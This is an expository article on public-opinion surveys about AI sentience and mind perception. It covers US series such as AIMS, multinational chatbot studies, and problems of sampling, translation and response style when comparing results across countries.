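# Surveys of belief in AI sentience: narrow samples, translation and comparability across cultures

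## What the surveys ask and why the sample and the language matter

In surveys of belief in AI sentience, researchers ask members of the public whether artificial intelligence systems have inner lives, and how people ought to treat them if they do. The systems range from chatbots such as ChatGPT to household robots and machines that nobody has built yet. The subject drew wide press attention in 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, had developed subjective experience. Most respondents since then have been Americans or other English speakers who answered in English, so it is unclear how far their answers hold for anyone else.

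Opinion surveys measure what people believe about machine consciousness, so they cannot settle whether a machine is conscious. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) treats this limit as a reason to do more surveys, because philosophers have never agreed on how to tell whether a machine has experiences, while researchers can find out what people believe, and those beliefs have social consequences whether or not machines are conscious. The paper describes public views as still fluid, though they may soon harden.

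### The questions and their terms

Researchers ask the public roughly four questions: whether any AI is sentient now, whether one ever could be, what AI can feel, and how people should treat it. Each question relies on words that people use loosely in ordinary speech.

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pleasure and pain. Consciousness is broader and means having subjective experience of any kind. A creature that saw colours but never liked or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient. Surveys differ in which of these they ask about. For the American survey series AIMS, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 2024) defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences". Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) asked instead about "subjective experience", a term that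 covers both consciousness and sentience. They explained it to respondents as experiencing the world from a single point of view, whether by perceiving or by feeling.

Moral status, which some studies call moral standing, means counting morally for one's own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for others. Psychologists use "mind perception" to mean attributing mental capacities to a being, whether or not it has them, as a child does when apologising to a chair after kicking it.

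A retired teacher who uses a chatbot every day might suspect that it has some dim point of view and that her words appear to it somehow, but be sure that nothing ever pleases or hurts it. She would then consider it conscious but not sentient. She might also say that people should be polite to it because rudeness is a bad habit, but that it has no moral status, since her reason for politeness has to do with people. A newspaper could accurately count her as a believer or a sceptic, depending on which answers it used.

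Real respondents split in a similar way. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. They rated ChatGPT level with a rock on the capacity for pleasure and pain. But they rated every AI system above the rock, though below an ant, on how wrong it would be to harm it and what treatment it deserved. Some of the gap between the AI systems and the rock may reflect respect for property, since smashing a robot dog wrongs its owner.

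Small choices of wording matter too. In Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, 68 percent agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" experience feelings. The figure is a poor guide to beliefs about AI, because someone who thinks dogs have feelings and robots don't has every reason to agree.

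The form of the answer also matters. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities, and the median American adult in their sample put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 5 percent. Someone with that view would be unlikely to answer yes if the only choices were yes, no and not sure. The median for the year 2100 was 60 percent, so people answer very differently when asked whether AI has subjective experience now and whether it ever could. Views on how such an AI should be treated also vary with the specific proposal. Strong majorities thought that an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions, while giving it civil and political rights was among the least popular proposals.

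### Two dimensions of mind perception

Psychologists had generally assumed that people place things on a single scale from less mind to more. Gray, Gray and Wegner tested this assumption in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), and their scheme still shapes how researchers ask what an AI can feel.

The survey used 13 characters. Seven were living human forms: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with gaze, facial expressions and babble. Each visitor to the survey's website picked one of 18 mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain, and then saw all 78 possible pairs of characters. For each pair, the visitor marked on a five-point scale which character was more capable of it, or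 that both were equal. Six further versions asked for personal judgments, such as which character the visitor would save from destruction. The analysis drew on 2,399 completed surveys.

The researchers averaged the ratings to give each character one score for each capacity, such as pain or planning. They then correlated the capacities across the 13 characters. Fear and hunger, for example, correlated if the characters that scored high on one also scored high on the other. A factor analysis, which reduces many correlations to a few underlying dimensions, produced two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience included 11 capacities, among them hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. Agency included seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

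The first factor explained 88 percent of the variance in the 18 capacities (15.85 of 18 units), and the second explained 8 percent (1.46 units). The older view that minds differ along a single scale, from less mind to more, was therefore mostly right for these characters, and the second dimension probably depends a good deal on the few that don't fit that scale. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience. According to Ladak and colleagues' summary of the results, Kismet's agency score was between those of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, and its experience score was about the same as the dead woman's.

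The division is useful because it is linked to moral judgment. Respondents' views on which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). Their views on which character it would be more painful to harm correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). People who think a machine can plan but cannot feel pain may therefore be ready to blame it but not much inclined to protect it.

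Gray and colleagues' questionnaire defined "consciousness" as being capable of "having experiences and being aware of things". In their supplement, it loads almost equally on experience (0.71) and agency (0.69). Someone who tells a pollster that an AI is conscious may have either kind of capacity in mind.

The respondents came through links on other psychology groups' pages and on lists of online studies. They were 78 percent white and 70 percent Christian; 1 percent were Muslim and 1 percent Hindu. Some of the characters they rated were also placed in the United States. The man was an accountant in New York, and the woman worked at a Chicago advertising agency. The dog was a springer spaniel and "a beloved member of the Graham family". Gray and colleagues checked whether nine traits of the respondents, such as sex, age, religious belief and political party, affected the characters' scores,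 but the nine did not include country or language. Of 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, about twice the 12 or so expected by chance at the usual threshold. Republicans, for instance, saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did.

### The WEIRD critique

Three years later, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, criticized drawing conclusions about people in general from samples of this kind. They called the typical participants WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They reported that 68 percent of the people studied in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007 were in the United States, and 96 percent were in Western industrialized countries, which held 12 percent of the world's population. In the top social psychology journal, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of students taking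 psychology courses.

This would matter little if people everywhere responded alike, or if Western students were near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues checked by collecting studies that had run the same task in different populations. They compared industrialized societies with small-scale ones, Western societies with non-Western ones, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. In each comparison, they found cases where the usual participants were at an extreme of the range.

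Their most striking case is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari did not see the illusion. Societies also differed in how people shared money. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Among adults from 15 societies, the Americans gave away the most, nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia.

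These findings are easy to overinterpret. Henrich and colleagues also listed similarities between populations, including the recognition of basic emotions in faces and the ability to understand that another person holds a false belief, which developed in every population studied, though at different ages. They expected many more to emerge from a full review. They took no position on what causes the differences. They also looked for a rule to predict which findings would hold elsewhere, but found none that their evidence supported.

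They also left out personal values and personality traits, because nobody assumes those are the same everywhere. The critique therefore applies to some AI survey findings more than others. Whether a chatbot has feelings is a matter of opinion, and few researchers would be surprised if Americans and Indonesians disagreed about it, so the critique adds little there beyond a reminder to say whose opinion it is. It matters more for a claim such as "people perceive minds along two dimensions", which is about how human beings think but is based on one website's visitors.

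A narrow sample leaves a finding untested in other populations but doesn't make it false. Henrich and colleagues say that a WEIRD sample is good enough to show that something occurs in human beings at all. In the 2023 AIMS data, about 10 percent of Americans believed that ChatGPT was sentient. This shows that adults can hold the belief, but not whether it is more or less common in Nigeria.

### Who answers, what they understand, how they mark the scale

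Discussions of WEIRD samples tend to run three problems together, though a study can suffer from any one of them without the others.

Survey results depend partly on who is asked. Suppose a firm polls 1,000 people in some country through a smartphone app, and 40 percent say that chatbots have feelings. If six in ten adults there own a smartphone, and only 10 percent of the others would have said yes, the national figure is 28 percent. Polling another ten thousand app users would still produce 40 percent. Samples from the same country can also differ. In late 2024, researchers put the AIMS questions to two American samples from different recruitment panels, and 17 percent of one and 11 percent of the other said that sentient AIs already exist (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

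Even with flawless random samples, a translated question can mean something different to respondents. For example, a survey firm could ask people in two countries whether chatbots are conscious. In the second country, the translator might choose a word that also describes a patient who has woken from an anaesthetic and can answer the nurse. Because chatbots answer too, 70 percent of people there might say yes, against 20 percent in the first country. Yet long interviews could show that people in both countries believe chatbots respond but feel nothing.

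Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accepted that psychology's samples were badly unbalanced. But they suggested that players of economic games in different societies may have understood the situation differently, in which case the results need not reveal any deep difference in psychology. Henrich and colleagues' general reply to doubts about method was that their evidence came from many disciplines and techniques, from perceptual judgments to decisions with real money at stake. A poll about AI lacks that variety, since it consists only of a question and a set of answers. Societies are also known to treat the concepts in the question differently. Luhrmann (2021), in *Mind*, writes that all ethnographies describe people who think, feel and are aware, but that societies disagree about where the mind stops and the world begins, and about who or what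 has a mind.

The answer scale can also make countries look different when their beliefs are the same. Suppose two women in different countries both understand the statement "chatbots can suffer" and think it quite unlikely. They rate it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first marks 1 because people in her country like to state opinions firmly, and the second marks 3 because the ends of a scale seem rude in hers. If a few thousand respondents in each country answered as they did, researchers would report a two-point national difference in beliefs about AI that came only from how people use the scale. A habit of answering in a certain way, whatever the question, is called a response style. Gray and colleagues' paired comparisons offer some protection, since a person who favors extreme answers will exaggerate the distance between a robot and a frog but still put the same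 one ahead. Most AI surveys use agreement scales or ratings of one thing at a time. For those, statisticians have tests of measurement invariance, which check whether answers relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group.

Unrepresentative samples, poor translations and reluctance to choose extreme answers, such as 1 on a numbered scale, need largely different remedies. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. The errors can also offset one another. If a translated word raises scores in one country and a dislike of strong statements lowers them, that country's average may match its neighbour's even though the two populations believe quite different things.

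## Surveys of Americans and other single-country samples

The longest series of American surveys on AI sentience is AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), which the nonprofit Sentience Institute has run five times since 2021. The institute published the latest results in *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on a supplementary AIMS survey about chatbots and AI risk. The polling company YouGov (2026) asked Americans about AI consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to the American public and to AI researchers.

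| Survey | Country and language | Date | Respondents | Recruitment | Question about existing AI | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, main AIMS series | US, English | Late 2021; spring 2023; late 2024; Nov 2025; Nov 2026 | 1,232; 1,169; 1,099; 1,151; 1,344 | Ipsos and other online panels, balanced to the census | "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient?" | Yes: 18% in 2021, 17% in 2024 and 2026 |
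| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS supplement | US, English | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | As in the main series | "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?" | Yes: about 10% |
| Pauketat and colleagues, second AIMS sample | US, English | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,510 | Prolific, an online recruitment platform | As in the main series | Yes: 11% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, public | US, English | May 2024 | 825 | Prolific | How likely, from 0 to 100%, "that an AI system exists in 2024 (today) that has subjective experience" | Median: 5% |
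| Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers | Several countries, English | May 2024 | 582 | Emails to authors at leading AI conferences and a journal | As for the public | Median: 1% |
| YouGov | US, English | March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | YouGov's own online panel, weighted | How likely "that some artificial intelligence (AI) systems will eventually develop consciousness" | "They already have": 7% |

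All of the American samples came from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. The survey firms match or weight their respondents to the census on traits such as age and education. None of the samples is a probability sample, in which people are drawn at random and nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

In 2026, 17 percent of AIMS respondents believed that sentient AI already existed, but only 7 percent of YouGov's believed that conscious AI did. Sentience is the narrower idea, so one would expect the difference to go the other way. The most likely reason is the question format. YouGov asked mainly about the future and offered "They already have" as one of six answers, so a person who half suspected that today's chatbots were conscious could choose "Probably will happen". The AIMS team offered only yes, no and not sure. The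 two surveys' results are closer on the future. Forty percent of YouGov's respondents thought that AI had become conscious or would, and 35 percent of the main AIMS sample in 2024 thought that sentient AI was possible.

Earlier surveys raised a similar counting problem. Dreksler and colleagues cite Colombatto and Fleming's *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024) and AIMS as evidence that a sizable fraction of people are unsure whether current AI has subjective experience or think it may have some. Those results are dated because chatbots were much weaker then than in 2026, but the ambiguity remains. In Dreksler's own public sample, the median estimate of the chance that existing AI has subjective experience was only 5 percent, but a quarter of those who gave probabilities put it at 25 percent or more.

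### Five years of AIMS

The share of Americans who think some current AI is sentient hardly changed between 2021 (18 percent) and 2026 (17 percent), although ChatGPT and its rivals appeared in between. Each wave has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the one-point fall could easily be due to chance.

Opinions about how to treat sentient AI did change. Agreement that sentient AIs should be treated with respect fell from 75 to 64 percent, and support for welfare standards to protect them fell from 59 to 51 percent. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023, 66 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2026. The margin of error for a difference between two waves is roughly 4 points, so shifts of 8 to 11 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

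A repeated survey measures change well because a constant error cancels out between waves. If the panels overstate some attitude by six points in every wave, the trend is still right even though the level is wrong. The trend is wrong only if the error changes, for instance if panel members took up chatbots much faster than other people did. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about the AIMS trends.

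The percentages also have different bases. In the AIMS results through 2024, the agreement figures exclude respondents who chose "no opinion", while the figures for belief in current sentience include all respondents. If a fifth of the sample had no opinion about respect, 64 percent agreement would be 51 percent of all respondents.

Fading belief in AI minds probably doesn't explain the fall in moral concern. The belief that sentient AI exists was stable, and the tendency to see AI as having emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 but was back at its 2021 level in 2026. Janet Pauketat, who led the project, thinks people are reacting against the moral inclusion of sentient AIs as though such AIs had already arrived. Worry about harm from AI grew over the same years, and in the 2023 supplement, respondents who saw AI as more of a threat tended to show less concern for how people treat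 it. These are correlations, though, and a third factor, such as general dislike of technology companies, could produce both the worry and the lower concern.

### Forecasts from the public and from AI researchers

Dreksler and colleagues compared the views of AI researchers and the public, and found that they mostly agreed on when AI might have subjective experience. The researchers' median probability that such an AI exists was 1 percent for 2024, 25 percent for 2034 and 70 percent for 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 percent. The clearest difference was over whether it would ever happen. The median member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that no AI would ever have subjective experience, while the median researcher gave 10 percent.

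Answers in both groups varied widely around these medians. The middle half of the public's answers for 2100 ran from about 24 to 95 percent, and the middle half of the researchers' from 30 to 95 percent.

The forecasts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Some respondents gave a probability for each of three years, and the rest gave the year in which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The public's 60 percent for 2100 came from the first version, while members of the public who answered the second expected the probability to reach 90 percent by 2075. The second version had no way to answer "never", which may have pulled the dates forward. However, when Dreksler's team fitted a curve to each person's answers, the dates at which the curves passed 50 percent did not differ significantly between the two versions.

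American forecasts vary widely between surveys. In Dreksler's second version, both groups gave 2050 as the median year for a 50 percent chance. AIMS respondents instead make a single guess at how many years away sentient AI is, and Pauketat and colleagues summarize the public's expectation as two to five years.

The two groups disagreed more about which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do well. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to match a skilled human as a therapist, a judge or the author of a complex book. There was no task on the list for which a majority of the researchers thought this. If AI systems come to do such work well, members of the public who hold this view will have to drop it or conclude that the systems have experiences. Their beliefs may therefore be less stable than the researchers'.

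The median member of the public wanted to be 67 percent confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it some moral consideration, and the median researcher wanted to be 65 percent confident. Both groups' median estimates for existing AI were far lower.

The researchers are not a cross-section of their profession. Dreksler's team emailed authors who had published at major AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022, and 6.2 percent of those who received the invitation took part. The team told them the survey was about AI but not that it was about AI minds, so people with strong views on AI minds had no special reason to reply. The team calls its public sample nationally representative, but recruited it on Prolific, with quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

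### Two samples of the same country

Pauketat and colleagues tested how reliable such quotas are. In November and December 2024 they gave the AIMS questions to 1,099 people from Ipsos and other panels and to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. The Ipsos sample closely matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The Prolific sample matched it on age and sex and was close on ethnicity and region, but its members had more education and lower incomes than Americans in general.

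| | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI exists now: yes / no / not sure | 17% / 45% / 38% | 11% / 64% / 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: yes / no / not sure | 35% / 25% / 40% | 41% / 25% / 34% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Average score for mind perception | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Average score for moral concern | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Average score for perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 |
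| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |

The two samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the AIMS items. With this many respondents, even small differences are statistically significant, so their size and direction matter more. Prolific respondents were much more certain that no sentient AI exists, yet more of them thought sentient AI was possible. A single correction, such as adding five points to every Prolific figure, would therefore not work.

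The usual remedy for an unbalanced sample is weighting, which gives less weight to answers from over-represented groups. It would work here if, say, non-religious liberals on Prolific answered like non-religious liberals elsewhere. Pauketat and colleagues checked this with a Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, which estimates how much of the gap between two groups comes from differences in their make-up. Traits such as age, income, politics and exposure to AI explained only 4 percent of the gap in moral concern. Based on these traits, the Prolific respondents should have scored about two points higher than the Ipsos sample on mind perception, but they scored five points lower.

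The members of the two panels therefore differ in some way that the team didn't measure. Careless answering may explain a small part of the gap. A respondent who picks at random among yes, no and not sure will say yes a third of the time, which inflates the figures for rare beliefs. But if one person in ten did this, a true figure of 11 percent would rise only to about 13 percent, well short of 17.

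The Ipsos sample is also an imperfect benchmark, because its members volunteered for survey panels too. It is probably the more accurate sample because it matches the census on six traits, but the decomposition suggests that matching on such traits guarantees little. Researchers would need to put the same questions to a probability sample to learn which sample is closer to the truth.

Among individuals in the 2023 supplement, those who feared AI more tended to have less concern for it. But the Prolific sample had both less fear and less concern than the Ipsos sample. This comparison also complicates the idea that fear of AI reduces concern for it.

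A percentage from a single opt-in panel is uncertain by perhaps five to ten points, whatever the stated margin of error. This applies to much of the research on digital minds, where Prolific is a common source of respondents. An error of that size makes little difference to a finding such as "most Americans do not think that sentient AI exists", but it could account for a finding that one country is six points more sceptical than another, if the two samples came from different panels.

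American surveys can disagree even when they recruit through the same platform. In May 2024, 31 percent of Dreksler's Prolific respondents agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41 percent disagreed. About six months later, 57 percent of the AIMS respondents from Prolific supported a ban on sentient AI. Part of the gap arises because the AIMS figure excludes people without an opinion. Excluding the undecided from Dreksler's figure raises it to 43 percent. The other 14 points must come from the wording, the answer options, the intervening months or differences between the people who signed up.

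Answers to questions about legal protection vary just as much. In YouGov's survey, 14 percent of respondents said that AI systems should have any legal rights or protections if they became conscious, and 55 percent said they should not. In AIMS, about half supported welfare standards for sentient AI in the same year. Respondents may associate "legal rights" with lawsuits and votes, and "welfare standards" with the rules for farm animals.

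### Wording experiments and subgroups

National surveys are more reliable when they compare people within one sample. If researchers give two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of a panel, both halves share the panel's peculiarities, so a difference in their answers is probably due to the wording. Dreksler's two forecasting formats show how much such a comparison can reveal. The results may still not apply to other people. Pauketat and colleagues give the example of a message in favour of AI welfare that persuades a Prolific sample, which has many non-religious people and vegetarians, but not the general public.

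Comparing the main AIMS survey with its 2023 supplement is close to a wording experiment. The main survey specifies that the AIs are sentient. In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues repeated some items without that word, for example by asking whether robots and AIs in general deserve respect. They also surrounded the items with questions about safety instead of morality. Because the wording, the surrounding questions and the respondents all differed, any difference in the answers would be hard to attribute to the word "sentient" alone.

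National samples can also show how views differ between groups within a country. In the supplement, age, gender, political orientation, religiosity and exposure to AI were the most consistent predictors of attitudes, including how much mind people saw in chatbots. In YouGov's poll, 12 percent of adults under 30 trusted AI "a great deal" to make ethical decisions, compared with almost nobody over 64.

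Subgroups are small, however. YouGov's margin of error is 3.8 points for its whole sample, but it would be about 7.5 points for the 283 respondents under 30 and about 10.6 for the 141 Black respondents. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people can detect a wide gap between generations but not a moderate difference involving a minority group.

These patterns may not predict views in other countries. More religious countries, for example, need not hold the views of more religious Americans, because being religious in the United States goes together with particular politics, regions and churches. Religion may have a different connection with views about machines in Thailand or Senegal.

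### Surveys in Japan

National polls about AI outside the English-speaking world often cover subjects related to sentience rather than sentience itself. In Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family*, 24.9 percent of Japanese respondents thought more advanced AI would replace their friends and families, and 65.1 percent did not. The figure was around 30 percent in every age group up to the fifties, so people aged 60 and over must have been much more doubtful.

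A second Japanese survey, by the sociologist Masahiro Yamada, covered 8,200 people aged 20 to 59, according to Asia Business Daily's *My Ideal Type Who Says What I Want to Hear*, which relays a report in the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper. Of those who had used AI for personal purposes, 16.7 percent said they had at some time thought they were in love with it, including 7.5 percent who had "rarely" thought so. The article's headline gives the figure as 17 percent of Japanese people, but it covers only those who had used AI for personal purposes.

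Neither result measures belief in sentience. Someone may expect AI to replace friends because it is convenient, or because people are growing lonelier. Falling in love with a chatbot is more closely related to belief in its sentience, but people also fall in love with characters in novels without believing that the characters feel anything. The similarity between the Japanese figure of 16.7 percent for love and the American figure of 17 percent for sentience is a coincidence.

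Researchers have also run an interview-style survey in South Africa. It is more useful for learning how people understand the words than for estimating how many people hold a belief.

### From one country to the world

About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. If 17 percent of them would say that some current AI is sentient, and nothing is known about anyone else, the share of people worldwide who would say so is:

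world share = 0.04 × 17% + 0.96 × (share in all other countries)

From the American survey alone, we can conclude only that the world figure is between about 0.7 percent, if nobody outside the United States would say yes, and about 96.7 percent, if everybody there would.

A better American survey would barely narrow the range of possible values for the worldwide share of believers. Using the Prolific figure of 11 percent instead of 17 gives a range of 0.4 to 96.4 percent. Even a perfect census of American opinion would leave the range 96 points wide, because 96 percent of people live outside the United States.

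Nobody seriously believes that the true figure is near either end. People reject the extremes because they assume something about other countries, usually without saying what. The strongest assumption is that the rest of the world resembles the United States, which would make the world figure 17 percent. A weaker one is that the figure for the rest of the world is within 10 points of the American one, which would put the world figure between 7.4 and 26.6 percent. To justify the weaker assumption, researchers would need to have asked the question in many countries and found differences of no more than 10 points. Those countries would have to include some very unlike the United States, because agreement between Americans, Britons and Canadians would be little evidence of what Ethiopians believe.

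A still weaker assumption is that people elsewhere are at least as ready as Americans to see sentience in AI, which gives a range of 17 to 96.7 percent. Dreksler and colleagues' literature review offers some support for this assumption. It mentions several studies in which people from Eastern countries such as China and Japan attributed more mind to robots and similar technology than people from Western countries did. But those studies compared only a few countries, and the assumption also has to hold, at least on average, for South Asia, Africa and Latin America.

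Researchers could also reweight the American data to match the world's population, assuming that people with the same age, education, religion and experience of AI answer alike wherever they live. But in the Prolific comparison, adjusting for such traits could not reconcile two samples of Americans who answered the same English questions in the same two months. There is less reason to expect it to work between Ohio and Bangladesh.

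All of these calculations also assume that respondents everywhere understand the question the same way and that people who have never used a chatbot have a view to report.

The width of the range equals the share of the world's people who live in countries not yet surveyed, so surveying more countries narrows it without any assumption about the rest. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, so good national surveys in both would cut the range from 96 points to about 61. Another survey of Americans would not narrow it. Research that covers several countries, such as a recent five-country study, narrows it by the newly surveyed countries' combined share of the world's population.

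## Multinational studies of beliefs about AI minds

Researchers surveyed 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about AI minds. They presented the study in Strasbourg in June 2026 at *Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior*, a meeting of the European Association of Social Psychology (EASP). Their abstract, *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI*, reports that the countries differed on whether today's AI is conscious but that their expectations for the future converged.

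The averages in all five countries may be similar because people share a view of where the technology is heading. But they could also be similar because many people have no view and pick a middling answer when asked about machines that nobody has built.

The word "conscious" may also have meant different things in the two questions. Respondents who saw more experience or more agency in AI were more likely to attribute consciousness to it, but experience was the stronger predictor for current AI and agency was the stronger predictor for future AI. People may have judged today's chatbots by whether they can feel, and the AI of 2050 by whether it can make its own plans. If so, respondents across countries agree mainly that AI will become more independent, and they could still disagree about whether it will ever suffer.

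Respondents who saw more mind in AI also described it in more emotional terms. There was only a weak relationship between how emotional their own descriptions were and how emotional they assumed their society's to be, so people apparently don't just assume that others in their society see AI as they do. This relationship differed between countries, with India and South Africa standing out.

English is in wide official use in all five countries, so the study could have used a single English questionnaire. The abstract does not give the survey language or recruitment method. Both matter most for India, where only about one person in ten speaks English. A good American sample alone leaves a 96-point range for worldwide belief. Adding good samples from the other four countries would narrow that range by about 20 points, nearly 18 of them from India. If the Indian respondents represent only English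 speakers, the range would narrow by only about four points.

The samples are also fairly small. Five equal groups would have 494 people each, and a difference of up to six percentage points between two of them could easily be due to chance, even without any error from the panels.

### Ratings after a conversation with a chatbot

Most surveys ask about AI in general and leave respondents to imagine an example. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had every participant talk to a chatbot first. They ran two experiments with 3,500 people from ten countries to study anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to things that are not human.

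The first experiment, run from August to October 2024, included 200 Americans and 100 people from each of Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Each participant talked for four to five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday matters such as food. The chatbot had instructions not to pretend to be human. Participants then rated it on ten attributes, using five-point scales, and explained in their own words what had or had not made it seem human.

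About 68 percent rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike. Ratings for more specific attributes were even higher, but few people mentioned them unprompted.

| Attribute | Rated the chatbot as having it | Mentioned it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | Under 0.5% |

The 75 percent figure for consciousness is more than four times the share of Americans in AIMS who think some current AI is sentient. Much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked. AIMS respondents could answer "not sure", whereas these participants had to mark a point on a scale just after spending several minutes with a fluent, attentive chatbot. Many may have taken "conscious" to mean alert and responsive, which the chatbot was. The figure is therefore not good evidence that three quarters of people in ten countries believe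 GPT-4o has experiences.

In explaining their answers, some 32 percent of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 percent how well the chatbot understood their perspective, 23 percent the speed of its replies and 18 percent its authenticity. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism depends on how a chatbot writes and builds rapport, and that researchers should spend less effort on abstract debates about machine consciousness.

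This convincingly explains what prompts the impression of a human partner, but it is weaker evidence about what people believe. Someone who cites the light in the window as her reason for thinking her neighbour is at home still has a belief about the neighbour. The participants explained why the chatbot seemed human, but nobody asked them why they had rated it as conscious.

The counts are rough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sorted the answers into categories. On a test set of 100 participants, two human raters agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), mostly because of rarely mentioned categories such as consciousness. Even if the model missed half of all mentions of consciousness, the true share would be only about 1 percent.

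Participants answered in nine languages, far more than in most research on this subject. The researchers describe these as native languages, but they used English in Nigeria, where most people grow up speaking another language, and Hindi in India, where it is the first language of fewer than half the population. The chatbot may also have been more pleasant to talk to in some languages than in others, in which case people in different countries were rating different experiences. The researchers had also planned a Chinese sample, but could not access the model from China at the time.

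The participants came from a commercial survey panel. The researchers call the samples nationally representative, but a percentage based on 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points even under ideal conditions. They also excluded 481 people, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 1,100. If inattention was more common in some countries, the exclusions changed those samples more.

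### Two groups of countries

The average "humanlike" rating was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues defined these two groups after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate the gap between them. But the exaggeration can't be large. If all ten countries had held the same view, sorting them by score and splitting them six and four would have produced a gap of about 0.2 points by chance, compared with the observed gap of 0.69.

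The difference between the groups of countries is small, however, compared with the differences among individuals. Based on a calculation from the published averages and spreads, the group a person's country belongs to accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in ratings. Country differences matter about as much in attitudes to AI more generally. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a survey that research institutes ran in 29 countries, with questions about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries explained 5 to 7 percent of the variation, and the rest was between people in the same country. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what an individual thinks of a chatbot, although the averages for countries such as Egypt and Germany may still be well apart.

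Culture is one possible reason for the split. The team found that countries culturally more distant from the United States tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of 0.52), but with only ten countries this could be due to chance. Wealth also matches the split, since the four countries with low ratings are all rich and the other six are not. Panel membership may also matter, because in a country where many people are offline, those who take online surveys are probably unusually interested in technology.

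Response styles could produce the same pattern if Mexicans and Nigerians use the top of a scale more freely than Germans and Japanese do. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence of scalar invariance, meaning that people with the same underlying view give the same rating whatever their country. The usual tests require several questions about one attitude. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues chose their ten items to cover different attributes and did not intend them to form a single scale, so the main comparison between countries depends on one item.

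Assuming that people elsewhere are at least as ready as Americans to see sentience in AI would considerably narrow the estimate of worldwide belief. Earlier studies supported this assumption by finding that East Asians attributed more mind to robots than Westerners did. In these ratings, however, Japan and South Korea were in the same low group as the United States. The high ratings came from South and Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, mostly regions for which there had been little evidence either way. Taken at face value, the ratings suggest that the assumption may be right, but for different countries from the ones that first suggested it.

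### Being humanlike and having a mind

A few months before ChatGPT's release in 2022, *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska) argued that researchers had been using the word "anthropomorphism" for several distinct habits of thought. A person can, for example, believe that a robot has thoughts without believing that it resembles a human.

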